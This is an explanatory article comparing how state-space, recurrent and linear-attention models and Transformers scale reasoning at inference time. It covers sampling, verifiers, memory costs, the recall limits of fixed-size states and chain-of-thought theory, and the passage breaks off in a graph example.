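# Whether State-Space Models, RNNs and Linear Attention Can Scale Reasoning at Inference Time as Well as Transformers

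## What does it mean for reasoning to scale at inference time?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Developers train a model once and then run it many times, and running it is called inference. For years, most gains in answer quality came from training larger models on more text. A second source of gains became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI announced its model o1. A trained model gives better answers to hard questions in mathematics, science and programming when it uses more computation while answering. This is called inference-time reasoning scaling, or test-time scaling.

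Most of the early evidence that reasoning can scale at inference time comes from Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Transformers use full attention, which lets each new token draw on every earlier token, so the computation per token grows as the text gets longer. State-space models, recurrent neural networks (RNNs) and linear-attention models avoid this growth by carrying a fixed-size memory from token to token. They generate long texts with less computation but may lose details along the way. Whether they turn extra computation into better answers as well as Transformers do depends on how that computation is used and on what "as well" means.

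### Longer chains of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so some problems need more computation than a single token can get. A model that writes down a partial result can build on it in later steps. *Rethinking Sequence Models* (Kulkarni, 2025) calls lengthening one chain sequential scaling and generating many chains parallel scaling.

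Some models now let users adjust how long they reason. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a Transformer that takes an effort value between 1 and 100 in its instructions. During reinforcement learning (training by reward), the developers subtracted a penalty for long reasoning that shrank exponentially as the requested effort rose, so the model learned to write more at higher values. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Values between 60 and 80 gave most of the top accuracy with less than half the tokens used at 100.

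On multiple-choice questions, the curve can be even flatter. *ReasonLab* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on improved GPT-5-4 by 12.74 percentage points but Claude Sonnet 4 by only 2.10. Increasing the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added between 0.48 and 2.10 points across four model families. These results don't settle how much long reasoning chains can help, however.

At the medium setting, the models used 590 to 1,611 tokens per question, 7% to 20% of their limit. Raising a limit that the models don't reach reveals little about whether longer reasoning chains help.

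Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, studied which parts of a reasoning chain are useful in Qwen3.5-9B, a model in which three of every four layers carry a fixed-size memory and the fourth uses attention. Every 2,048 tokens, Lorup interrupted the model's thinking and made it state an answer. On a set of 1,276 hard problems, 54% of the thinking came after the answer had stopped changing. Some problems still needed longer chains. A limit of 32K tokens cut off 213 chains, and when Lorup let those run to as many as 80K, the model solved 32 more problems. A high token limit therefore helps on a minority of problems, and a model that loses track of its own text after 40,000 tokens would miss much of that benefit.

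### Repeated sampling and pass@k

A model samples each token from a probability distribution it computes, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. The same question can therefore produce a different chain each time. Repeated sampling means generating many independent answers to one problem, then choosing or combining among them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) evaluates this method by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, and precision, how often the correct sample can be identified among those generated.

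Coverage with k samples also has the name pass@k. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k answers and see whether one is right, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generated a larger number N of answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated how likely a random selection of k from the N is to include a correct one:

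pass@k = mean over problems of [ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k) ]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(N, k) counts all selections of k samples, and C(N − c, k) counts the selections that contain only wrong answers. For a problem with N = 10 samples, of which c = 2 are correct, the formula gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.20 at k = 1 and 1 − 70/210, about 0.67, at k = 4. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ instead gives 0.59. Chen and colleagues warn that this simpler estimate is biased, and on average it is too low.

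*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes independent samples and an N well above k. In the example above, pass@9 is exactly 1 because any nine samples must include at least one of the two correct answers. That result is due more to the small N than to the model.

Models can solve many more problems when they sample more answers. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, an early OpenAI code-writing model, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software issues in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250.

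How accuracy grows with the number of samples matters for comparing architectures. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that k samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. The failure rate averaged over a benchmark falls much more slowly, often as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this to the problems with very small p. Ten samples all fail about one time in a thousand when p = 0.5, but about nine times in ten when p = 0.01. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy with one sample and very different accuracy with a thousand, if one of them has more problems with p close to zero.

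### Choosing among the samples

Coverage becomes correct answers only when something picks out the right sample. For some tasks a verifier exists: unit tests run a program, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. Success then equals coverage, as far as the verifier is reliable. (It may not be: Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution.)

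Most questions have no such check. Majority voting picks the most common final answer among the samples. Best-of-N uses a reward model, a second network trained to score answers, and keeps the answer with the highest score. Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Slow, Fast*, often found it better than plain best-of-N. The methods can disagree. Suppose three samples end in 42 (scores 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3), two end in 17 (0.6 and 0.5) and one ends in 8 (0.7). Majority voting returns 42, best-of-N returns 8, and weighted best-of-N returns 17.

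Sampling more answers per problem and selecting among them raised o1's accuracy. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the model averaged 74% on AIME 2024, an exam for strong high-school mathematicians, with a single sample per problem. A vote among 64 samples gave 83%, and re-ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function gave 93%.

Without a good scorer, extra samples soon stop helping. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best of the voting and reward-model methods improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting will miss a correct answer that appears in only two of 10,000 samples. The gap persists in newer models, even with few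 samples. On 498 problems, Lorup measured Qwen3.5-9B at 86.5% with one sample, 88.3% with a majority vote over four, and 91.9% when at least one of four had to be correct (pass@4). Better scorers can close part of the gap. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes a verifier that processes all the samples together and improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over other verifiers.

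Independent samples may not be the best use of a token budget. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models with the same token budget, using either independent chains with a majority vote or chains that build on earlier attempts. Building on earlier attempts did better in 95.6% of configurations. This result is less encouraging for recurrent models, because a model has to remember an earlier attempt to build on it.

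### What a token costs

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through all the layers. An attention layer computes three vectors from the current token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the key of every earlier token, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. The layer in effect reads the earlier tokens that get large weights. Each layer has several heads that do this in parallel.

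The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the system stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Processing token t requires reading t entries, including its own, so a chain of n tokens takes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 reads per head. That is about half a million reads for 1,000 tokens and two million for 2,000. Doubling the length quadruples the attention work but only doubles the cache, which gains one entry per token.

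The same number of tokens can require different amounts of work. One chain of 32,768 tokens needs four times the attention work of four chains of 8,192 tokens each. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a study of diminishing returns from long chains, counts 8,000 tokens as 16 times the work of 500. This ratio holds for the parts of the network that do constant work per token, but for full attention it is 256.

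The quadratic term dominates only in long sequences, though. Brown and colleagues approximate the number of arithmetic operations for the token at position s as 2 × (P + 2 × L × D × s), where P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers and D the width of the network. For Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the attention term, 2 × L × D × s, equals P at around 31,000 tokens.

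When many chains run at once, generation reaches a different limit much sooner. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) argues that moving data from memory to the processor slows generation more than arithmetic does. Each step has to read the model's weights and the cache. For a single Llama-3-8B chain, the cache becomes larger than the weights at about 122,500 tokens. Chains that run together share one reading of the weights, but each must read its own cache, so this length is divided by the number of chains. With 64 chains, it is about 1,900 tokens per chain.

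The size of the cache is easy to work out. Every token adds a key and a value for each key-value head in each layer. For 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, that makes

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token,

which is Singh's figure for Llama-3-8B. A chain of 32,768 tokens then needs 4 GiB, and 64 such chains that share no prefix need 256 GiB. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator chip, has 80 GB, which leaves room for fourteen of the chains beside the weights. Samples of the same question do have the prompt in common, and the system can store that part once. The saving is small when prompts are short and chains are long: *KV-LTM* (2026) puts a 500-token prefix at 65.5 MB, so sharing it among 64 chains saves roughly 4 GB out of 275.

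State-space, linear-RNN and linear-attention layers, commonly called recurrent layers, each keep a fixed-size block of numbers, called the state, and update it at every token. The state takes the same memory after 32,768 tokens as after one, and the work per token is also constant, so total work grows in proportion to length. But anything the chain of thought will need later has to stay in the state.

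Hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with some attention layers, need both a cache that grows with the length of the chain and a fixed allocation for each chain. Qwen3.6-27B has 16 full-attention layers among its 64, and *Minima-KV* (2026) puts its attention cache at 65,536 bytes per token, or 2 GiB for a 32K-token chain. With attention of the same shape in all 64 layers, the cache would be 8 GiB. The recurrent layers' fixed allocation is a disadvantage on a server that runs many short chains.

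Transformers have also come to need less memory and compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, achieved by sharing entries between layers and storing them in 4-bit numbers. A chain of 32,768 tokens takes about 29 MB. The model also uses sparse attention, which keeps the stored tokens but reads only a selected part of them at each step, so its arithmetic per token grows by just a quarter between a context of 4K tokens and one of a million. The cache still grows linearly, but it is far smaller. A recurrent model's advantage therefore depends heavily on which Transformer it is compared with.

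### Three meanings of "as well as Transformers"

Suppose a Transformer and a recurrent model take the same test, and the recurrent model generates each sample in half the time. The scores below are invented.

| Samples | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: time | Recurrent model: accuracy | Recurrent model: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 min | 55% | 0.5 min |
| 2 | 65% | 2 min | 60% | 1 min |
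| 4 | 70% | 4 min | 65% | 2 min |
| 8 | 75% | 8 min | 70% | 4 min |

One meaning is equal accuracy for the same number of tokens or samples. The recurrent model fails this standard because it trails by five points in every row. The comparison does not depend on hardware, so it is the natural test of what an architecture can do, provided the two models have had comparable training and are run with fair settings. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one 679-million-parameter model was 0.2 with a single sample and 0.8 with 100, so a shared temperature can favor either model.

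Another standard is that both models gain equally from each further doubling of tokens or samples. The recurrent model meets it here, because both columns rise by five points per doubling. Real curves can behave this way. Brown and colleagues found that, on a given task, models from one family have coverage curves of similar shape but shifted sideways, so a weaker model needs a roughly constant multiple of the samples to reach the same coverage. Points per doubling can mislead near the top of the scale, where a model that starts at 90% has less room to improve than one that starts at 50%, so comparing gains from the same starting accuracy is safer.

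The last meaning is equal or better accuracy for the same time or memory. Each model reaches 70% in four minutes, so they tie, but a recurrent model with a larger speed advantage would win. This standard matters to whoever pays for the hardware, and the result depends on the chip, the software, the number of chains and the type of attention. Paliotta and colleagues found that the different meanings gave different results in practice. Their recurrent and hybrid models had lower coverage than the Llama Transformers they were derived from at any given number of samples, but higher coverage for most time budgets. When the time budget was large, the Transformers were again more accurate than recurrent and hybrid models of the same size.

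The second meaning largely settles how long a win under the third can last. If the recurrent model always needs twice the samples, a twofold speed advantage closes the gap at every budget. If its gain per doubling is smaller, the multiple it needs keeps growing, and a fixed speed advantage eventually runs out. (Against full attention the advantage is not fixed, since it widens as chains get longer.)

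A faster model can draw more samples in the same time, but the gain in accuracy depends on how the final answer is chosen. In the MATH experiment of Brown and colleagues, drawing a hundred times more samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, by more than fifteen points. Accuracy rose by less than one point when voting or reward models chose the answer. A recurrent model that gives up some accuracy per sample for speed has its best chance in programming and formal proof, where a verifier can check every extra attempt.

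## What do recurrent and linear-attention models remember, and what do they lose?

After a recurrent layer processes a token, it can use only what its state has kept of that token. Linear attention is the simplest layer of this kind. Mamba-2, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) use the same kind of memory but have more control over what stays in it.

### From softmax attention to a single matrix

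Write kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of token i, and q for the query of the current token. Full attention returns

y = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q)

Here k·q is the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. (Real layers also divide the dot products by a constant.) Because each weight combines a key with the query inside an exponential, the layer can't add anything up before it has the query, so it has to keep every key and value.

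Without the softmax, the weight of token i is just kᵢ·q, and the sum rearranges:

y = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀ q) = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q = M q

The product v kᵀ is a table with one row for each number in the value and one column for each number in the key. M is the sum of these tables. The query no longer appears in it, so when a token arrives, the layer can compute M ← M + v kᵀ and discard the token's key and value. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) describes each such product as writing a key-value pair into memory. Multiplying M by a query reads from that memory. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, M holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. A KV cache for the same head reaches that size after 64 tokens.

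Many versions first pass the keys and queries through a function φ, chosen so that φ(k)·φ(q) approximates the exponential. The algebra stays the same, with φ(k) in place of k. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) points out that plain linear attention, unlike softmax, neither makes the weights for each query sum to one nor concentrates them on the best matches.

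### Interference between keys

M returns the stored values exactly only if the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other. Take a layer whose keys have two numbers and whose values have one, and store two pairs: the key k₁ = (1, 0) with the value 10, and the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with the value 20. Then

M = 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (22, 16)

Reading with k₁ gives 22 instead of 10. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so the second pair adds 0.6 × 20 = 12. Reading with k₂ gives 26 instead of 20.

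Softmax attention can avoid most of this with a longer query. If q is ten times k₁, the scores are 10 and 6, the weights are 98.2% and 1.8%, and the layer returns 10.2. Linear attention with the same query returns 220, the same mixture as before but ten times larger.

A key space of d dimensions has room for only d keys at right angles to one another. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) derived a capacity limit for linear attention, and Kulkarni traces the same weakness back to matrix memories from 1972. Storing more than d pairs inevitably causes some interference, but recall can still work because the errors have different signs and partly cancel. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) calculated how much interference remains in a simplified Mamba layer. The noise typically grows with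 the square root of the number of stored facts, so storing four times as many facts doubles it. For reliable recall, the state has to grow in proportion to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

### Forgetting: Mamba and Mamba-2

The simplest repair is to let old content fade. Mamba-2, a state-space model, multiplies the memory by a number α between 0 and 1 before each write:

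M ← αM + v kᵀ

The layer computes α from the current token, so it can keep nearly everything at one token and clear the memory at another. The original Mamba does this more finely, giving each entry of the state its own decay factor, exp(Δa), where a is a learned negative number and Δ is a step size the layer computes from the current token. The write is also multiplied by Δ, so a small Δ leaves the state almost untouched, while a large one erases old content and writes strongly. The name "selective" state-space model refers to this dependence on the input.

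In the two-key example, suppose α = 0.5 when the second pair arrives. M becomes (17, 16), and reading with k₂ gives 23 instead of 26, which is closer to the correct 20. But the first pair's own contribution falls from 10 to 5. Over a long chain of thought, the α values multiply, so keeping half of a value over 1,000 tokens requires an average α of about 0.9993.

*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) identifies another weakness of the Mamba-2 rule. It cannot remove a single outdated pair, because α shrinks all pairs equally.

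### Correcting: DeltaNet

DeltaNet first reads what the memory already returns for the new key, which is Mk, and writes only the difference:

M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ = M(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction the layer applies. Suppose a chain of thought sets a variable to 10 and later changes it to 30, and the layer uses the same key both times. Linear attention adds the two values and returns 40, while DeltaNet with β = 1 returns 30.

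Different keys that overlap are harder. In the two-key example with β = 1, the memory after the first write is (10, 0) and returns 6 for k₂. The error is 14, so the second write gives

M = (10, 0) + 14 × (0.6, 0.8) = (18.4, 11.2)

Reading with k₂ now gives exactly 20, but reading with k₁ gives 18.4 instead of 10, which is closer than linear attention's 22 but still far off. The memory (10, 17.5) would return both values. Finding it requires accounting for the overlap between all the keys, and DeltaNet corrects for only one key at a time. Wang and colleagues formalize this by treating memory as a regression problem, in which M should map every key to its value with the smallest total error. Linear attention ignores the correlations between keys, and Yang and colleagues show that each DeltaNet update is one step of gradient descent on the error for the newest pair.

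DeltaNet also lacks a quick way to clear its memory when the subject changes, since each write touches only one direction in key space.

### Doing both: Gated DeltaNet and KDA

Gated DeltaNet combines the two repairs:

M ← αM(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

The layer first multiplies the whole memory by α, then corrects what the scaled memory returns for the new key. With α near 1 it behaves like DeltaNet, and with α near 0 it erases almost all of the old memory. Yang and colleagues compared the rules in models of 1.3 billion parameters, which had to find one item hidden in a longer text. In the passkey test, the surrounding text is repetitive filler. In the harder test, the item is a UUID, a long random identifier.

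| Layer type | Passkey, 8K tokens | UUID, 1K tokens | UUID, 2K tokens | UUID, 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 30.4% | 64.4% | 47.6% | 4.6% |
| DeltaNet | 98.8% | 85.2% | 47.0% | 22.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8% | 86.6% | 84.2% | 27.6% |

Correcting helped most with the passkey, and the combination helped most with the UUID at 2K tokens. None of the three could reliably return a UUID from 4K tokens back, which is a short distance for a chain of thought.

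KDA, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kimi Linear* along with a hybrid model built on it, replaces the single α with a separate one for each coordinate, or channel, of the key:

M ← M Diag(α)(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

Diag(α) is a matrix with these decay rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M = (10, 20) and α = (1, 0.1), the decay leaves (10, 2). The layer has kept whatever it stored in the first channel and dropped most of the second, which a single α can't do. The order of the two factors matters, because per-channel decay followed by correction generally gives a different result from correction followed by decay. (Papers that store the transpose of M write the factors the other way round. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) do so in *Complex KDA*, and they also widen the ranges of α and β so that a layer can rotate its state.)

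Among large models, Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, and Siems and colleagues list others from Upstage, Z.ai, inclusionAI and the Kimi team that use KDA. In both layers, as *SWGDN* (2026) notes, the same β still sets how much old content the correction erases and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 instead gives erasing and writing separate gates for each channel.

This sequence makes the update rules' share of the improvement look clearer than it is. Mamba layers also contain a short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it. To remember "x = 7", the layer has to store the 7 under the key x, and the convolution brings the two tokens together. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, switched such parts on and off in tiny networks of about 29,000 parameters, all with the same state size. Adding the convolution raised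 recall of 32 pairs from 51.8% to 98.3% with the Gated DeltaNet rule and from 15.1% to 59.2% with the Mamba-2 rule. In a separate pair of layers, the advantage of a correction term over plain decay shrank from 26 points to 3 once both had the convolution. A better learning rate alone raised Gated DeltaNet without the convolution to 87.0%, so these figures also depend on tuning.

### The limit that no update rule removes

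If the states of all the layers in a recurrent model take up b bits in total, they can be in at most 2ᵇ configurations. Once the model has read a prompt, its output depends only on the state and its fixed weights, so two prompts that lead to the same state get the same answer. The model can therefore correctly repeat at most 2ᵇ prompts. With a vocabulary of D tokens there are D^L prompts of length L, so the share that the model can copy is at most 2ᵇ/D^L.

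Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a recurrent model can't reliably copy a random text that takes more bits to store than its state holds. With a state 20 bits too small, it copies fewer than one random text in a million correctly. A token from a 32,000-word vocabulary carries about 15 bits, so copying 10,000 random tokens takes a state of about 150,000 bits, and 20,000 tokens take twice that. This limit holds however many parameters the model has and however much it computes per token. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) studied associative recall, the task of returning the value that went with a given key. They proved in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* that the state must grow in proportion to the length of the input for this task too.

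The bound applies to arbitrary text. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so it takes fewer bits to store, and a reasoning chain rarely needs all of its earlier text. Keeping a running total takes very little memory, but quoting a long equation from 20,000 tokens back is much closer to the copying task when any of the earlier equations might be needed.

The bound is also loose at practical sizes. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits are enough to store at least 2,000 tokens from a 50,000-word vocabulary, and real models have far larger states. The bound therefore can't explain why a real model fails on 300 tokens.

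### Copying and lookup in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of Transformers with the same training text and similar sizes, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest Transformer copied passages of ordinary text much better than the largest Mamba model. When the researchers shuffled the words to make the text harder to compress, the largest Mamba model copied no string of 300 tokens correctly. In another test, the models had to find one person's number in a phone book. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Transformer again beat the largest Mamba model. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so weaker general language ability doesn't explain their failures.

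Another experiment by the same team shows when a fixed state is enough. The models had to find a short sequence in a longer text and return what followed it. Mamba generalized perfectly to inputs longer than those in training when the short sequence came first, because it only had to keep that sequence in its state until a match appeared. It did poorly on longer inputs when the short sequence came after the text. Much of a chain of thought resembles this harder case, because it becomes clear which earlier steps are needed only after they have been written.

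Arora and colleagues trained several architectures on lists of key-value pairs followed by queries. Within each architecture, a larger state almost always improved recall. Attention had perfect recall, but its memory grew with the text. They also trained language models of about 1.3 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. On common-sense questions with short prompts, the Transformer scored 47.6% and Mamba 46.8%. On FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, the Transformer scored 73.2% and Mamba 12.9%, a gap that an average over common benchmarks would hide.

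### How much of its state does a model use?

Work from 2026 measured this capacity and found that ordinary training leaves much of it unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small networks to recall random pairs and found that, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, linear attention stores about one association per 32 numbers in its state. The number of parameters and the layout of the state mattered much less. With 32,768 tokens, each association took 36 numbers, close to the roughly 37 predicted by Koren and colleagues' logarithmic law. In principle, two 16-bit numbers could record such a pair, so the layers are still far from the bound. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) also reports that recall rises steadily with state size in a gated linear-attention model, while softmax attention's recall stays above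 99.9% throughout.

At the state size of one layer in a 340-million-parameter language model, a single DeltaNet layer learned to return 3,442 of 4,096 associations. Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, with these results:

| Layer | Tokens copied correctly | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, no decay | 91.4% | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | 90.4% | 3,701 |
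| Gated DeltaNet | 88.0% | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention, one decay per head | 83.7% | 3,428 |
| Gated linear attention, one decay per channel | 66.8% | 2,738 |
| KDA | 48.5% | 1,988 |

KDA, the layer with the finest control over forgetting, came last in the copying test. Many of its channels never learned to keep their content almost unchanged, so it kept erasing information it would need. The test somewhat overstates how well all six layers perform, because the experimenters froze the state during the copying and supplied the correct previous token at each step. It also rewards pure retention, which real text does not. When the same researchers trained complete language models, KDA was the strongest recurrent layer overall.

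Among those language models, the recurrent ones had a prediction loss within 0.04 nats of the softmax model's on most tokens. The largest gaps came when a rare word reappeared at least 512 tokens later, after the same preceding token. There, the recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher, so softmax attention gave the right word roughly 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability. Repeated rare word pairs made up only 1.7% of the text, so ordinary training puts little weight on predicting them.

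Before it was fine-tuned directly on copying, the DeltaNet language model copied a 2,048-token passage with 56% accuracy, against 95.4% for softmax attention. At 4,096 tokens it did barely better than when it hadn't seen the passage at all. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens, and further training took it to 98% at 16,384, with the same fixed-size state. However, its accuracy at predicting text it had not seen before fell sharply, from 49.4% to 22.4%.

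Milder training kept most of the language ability. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within the training text and gave extra weight to tokens that a long context helps to predict. A KDA model trained this way throughout training scored 48.9% on document extraction, close to the 52.1% of a softmax model with standard training. Softmax models also improve with this method, so some gap remains.

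Getting single tokens right is also easier than getting a whole answer right. In tests that hide an item in a longer text, the standard KDA model predicted 91.9% of answer tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. On a slightly wider set of tests with the same prompt format, it wrote the complete answer correctly only 45.9% of the time. A reasoning chain that copies a long number from an earlier step has to get every digit right, since one wrong digit can make everything after it wrong.

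Boesch and Wee found that training can also determine whether a model retrieves anything. Their small networks could recall 32 pairs but did no better than chance when they had to retrieve one of only 4 pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens. When they trained an unchanged network on short distances first and gradually lengthened them, its accuracy rose from 2.1% to 100%. This worked in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 without the gradual increase. It's uncertain how far this result carries over to large models because the networks are tiny, but it is consistent with the larger experiments on copying.

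### What the state holds when attention is also there

A model that has some attention layers can use them for exact lookup. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran a context through two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, then deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up items in a small dictionary or list when they had only the cache, but accuracy fell to zero when they had only the state, even for very short lists.

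Instructions about how to answer showed the opposite pattern. When the context included an instruction to reply in a particular language, the state alone preserved 70% to 80% of the normal success rate, and the cache alone about 1%. The state also held something like a text's general topic. After a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the state were much more likely to confirm that "sleep" had been on the list.

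Deleting half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurred in training, which could explain part of the collapse. So Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its value from the first context and its language from the second. This is good evidence that the cache and the state carry different information in these two hybrids, but weaker evidence about recurrent layers in general. Purely recurrent models recall some items, and a recurrent layer trained alongside attention is under less pressure to learn to do so.

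### Why sparse attention is a different kind of design

Sparse attention also reduces the work per token, but by reading only part of a cache that usually still holds every token. If a layer reads at most 2,000 tokens per step, a chain of 32,000 tokens takes about 62 million reads per head, compared with 512 million under full attention. Choosing which tokens to read adds some work, and if that means scoring every earlier token, the total still grows quadratically, though with a much smaller constant.

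A sparse layer's stored memory grows with the text, so the 2ᵇ limit rises as the chain gets longer, and the layer can in principle copy text of any length. Its mistakes are also easier to undo, because a token the selection misses is still in the cache and a later query may find it, whereas a value that a recurrent layer has overwritten can't be recovered. The drawback is that the cache keeps growing.

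Sliding-window attention reads only the last w tokens, so the layer can discard everything older. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) counts its state as 2wd numbers for tokens of width d, plus a little bookkeeping. The bound on fixed-size states therefore applies to it just as it does to Mamba. Arora and colleagues combined a 64-token window with linear attention in a model called Based, hoping that the window would handle precise local matches and the linear attention would handle longer distances. In synthetic tests, such small windows recovered 90.8% of full attention's recall accuracy. But at 1.35 billion parameters, Based scored only 24.4% on the FDA extraction test, about twice Mamba's score and a third of the Transformer's.

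## Can writing out steps make up for a fixed-size memory?

The copying and lookup limits of recurrent models apply when a model answers right after reading its prompt. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, and those tokens might make up for the limits of its fixed-size state. Writing out steps gives any model more computation, but it adds memory only if the model can read those steps back.

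### What a written step adds

Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and each pass can use the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) compares some problems to a hard Sudoku, where each blank depends on the others and extra processors don't help. In a single pass, neither a Transformer nor a Mamba model can solve such problems in general, but a chain of thought lets either solve more of them. This argument concerns the worst case, and many instances in practice may have shortcuts.

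Some long calculations need very little memory. For example, one calculation starts with 27 and repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. It reaches 1 after 111 steps, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. A model that writes out each step only has to remember the current number and the count. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves, under a common assumption in complexity theory, that a recurrent model of constant size can solve some problems with a chain of thought that no such model can solve without one.

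Writing out steps also gives a Transformer scratch memory, because attention can read any earlier token. With enough written steps, a Transformer can in principle do any computation that an ordinary computer finishes in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length).

A recurrent model can't look back at earlier text. Each token it writes updates the state just as a prompt token does, and the model can use that token later only if the state retains it. Because the model chose the token using only its state, writing it down can't recover information about the prompt that the state had already lost.

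### Why a longer chain can't recover a lost detail

Wen and colleagues turned this into a theorem about four small tasks. In Index, the model must return the token at a given position in a text. In associative recall, it must return the token that followed a given token, and in c-gram retrieval, the token that followed a given sequence of several tokens. In counting, it must decide whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. In each task the question comes after the text.

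The theorem covers every model whose memory grows more slowly than the length n of the text (o(n) bits), including any model with a fixed-size state. For long enough texts, no such model solves any of the four tasks, however long its chain of thought. Transformers of constant size solve all four without a chain of thought, because an attention layer can match the question against every earlier token.

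In the proof, Anna has a text of n random bits and Bob has a position in it. Anna runs the model on the text and sends Bob only the final state. Bob enters the position and lets the model write as many steps as necessary before it answers with the bit at that position. If the model always answers correctly, Bob can recover the whole text by starting from the same state for each position, so the state must hold at least n bits. Writing out steps doesn't help because the model writes them using only the state, without access to the text.

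### A task that doesn't look like retrieval

Wen and colleagues then showed that a reasoning problem can contain a hidden lookup. Their example is deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two of its points.

Take a string of four bits, 0101. Points 1 to 4 stand for the four bits, and two more points, 5 and 6, serve as hubs. Each point whose bit is 0 connects to hub 5, and each point whose bit is 1 connects to hub 6:

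1–5, 2–6, 3–5, 4–6

The model reads these edges and then one more that joins two neighboring points, such as 2–3. In this string, bits 2 and 3 differ, so the new edge links the two hubs' groups and the graph is a tree. If the string is 0110 instead, the first four edges are 1–5, 2–6, 3–6 and 4–5. Adding 2–3 then creates a loop through 2, 3 and 6 and leaves 1, 4 and 5 disconnected from the rest, so the graph is not a tree.

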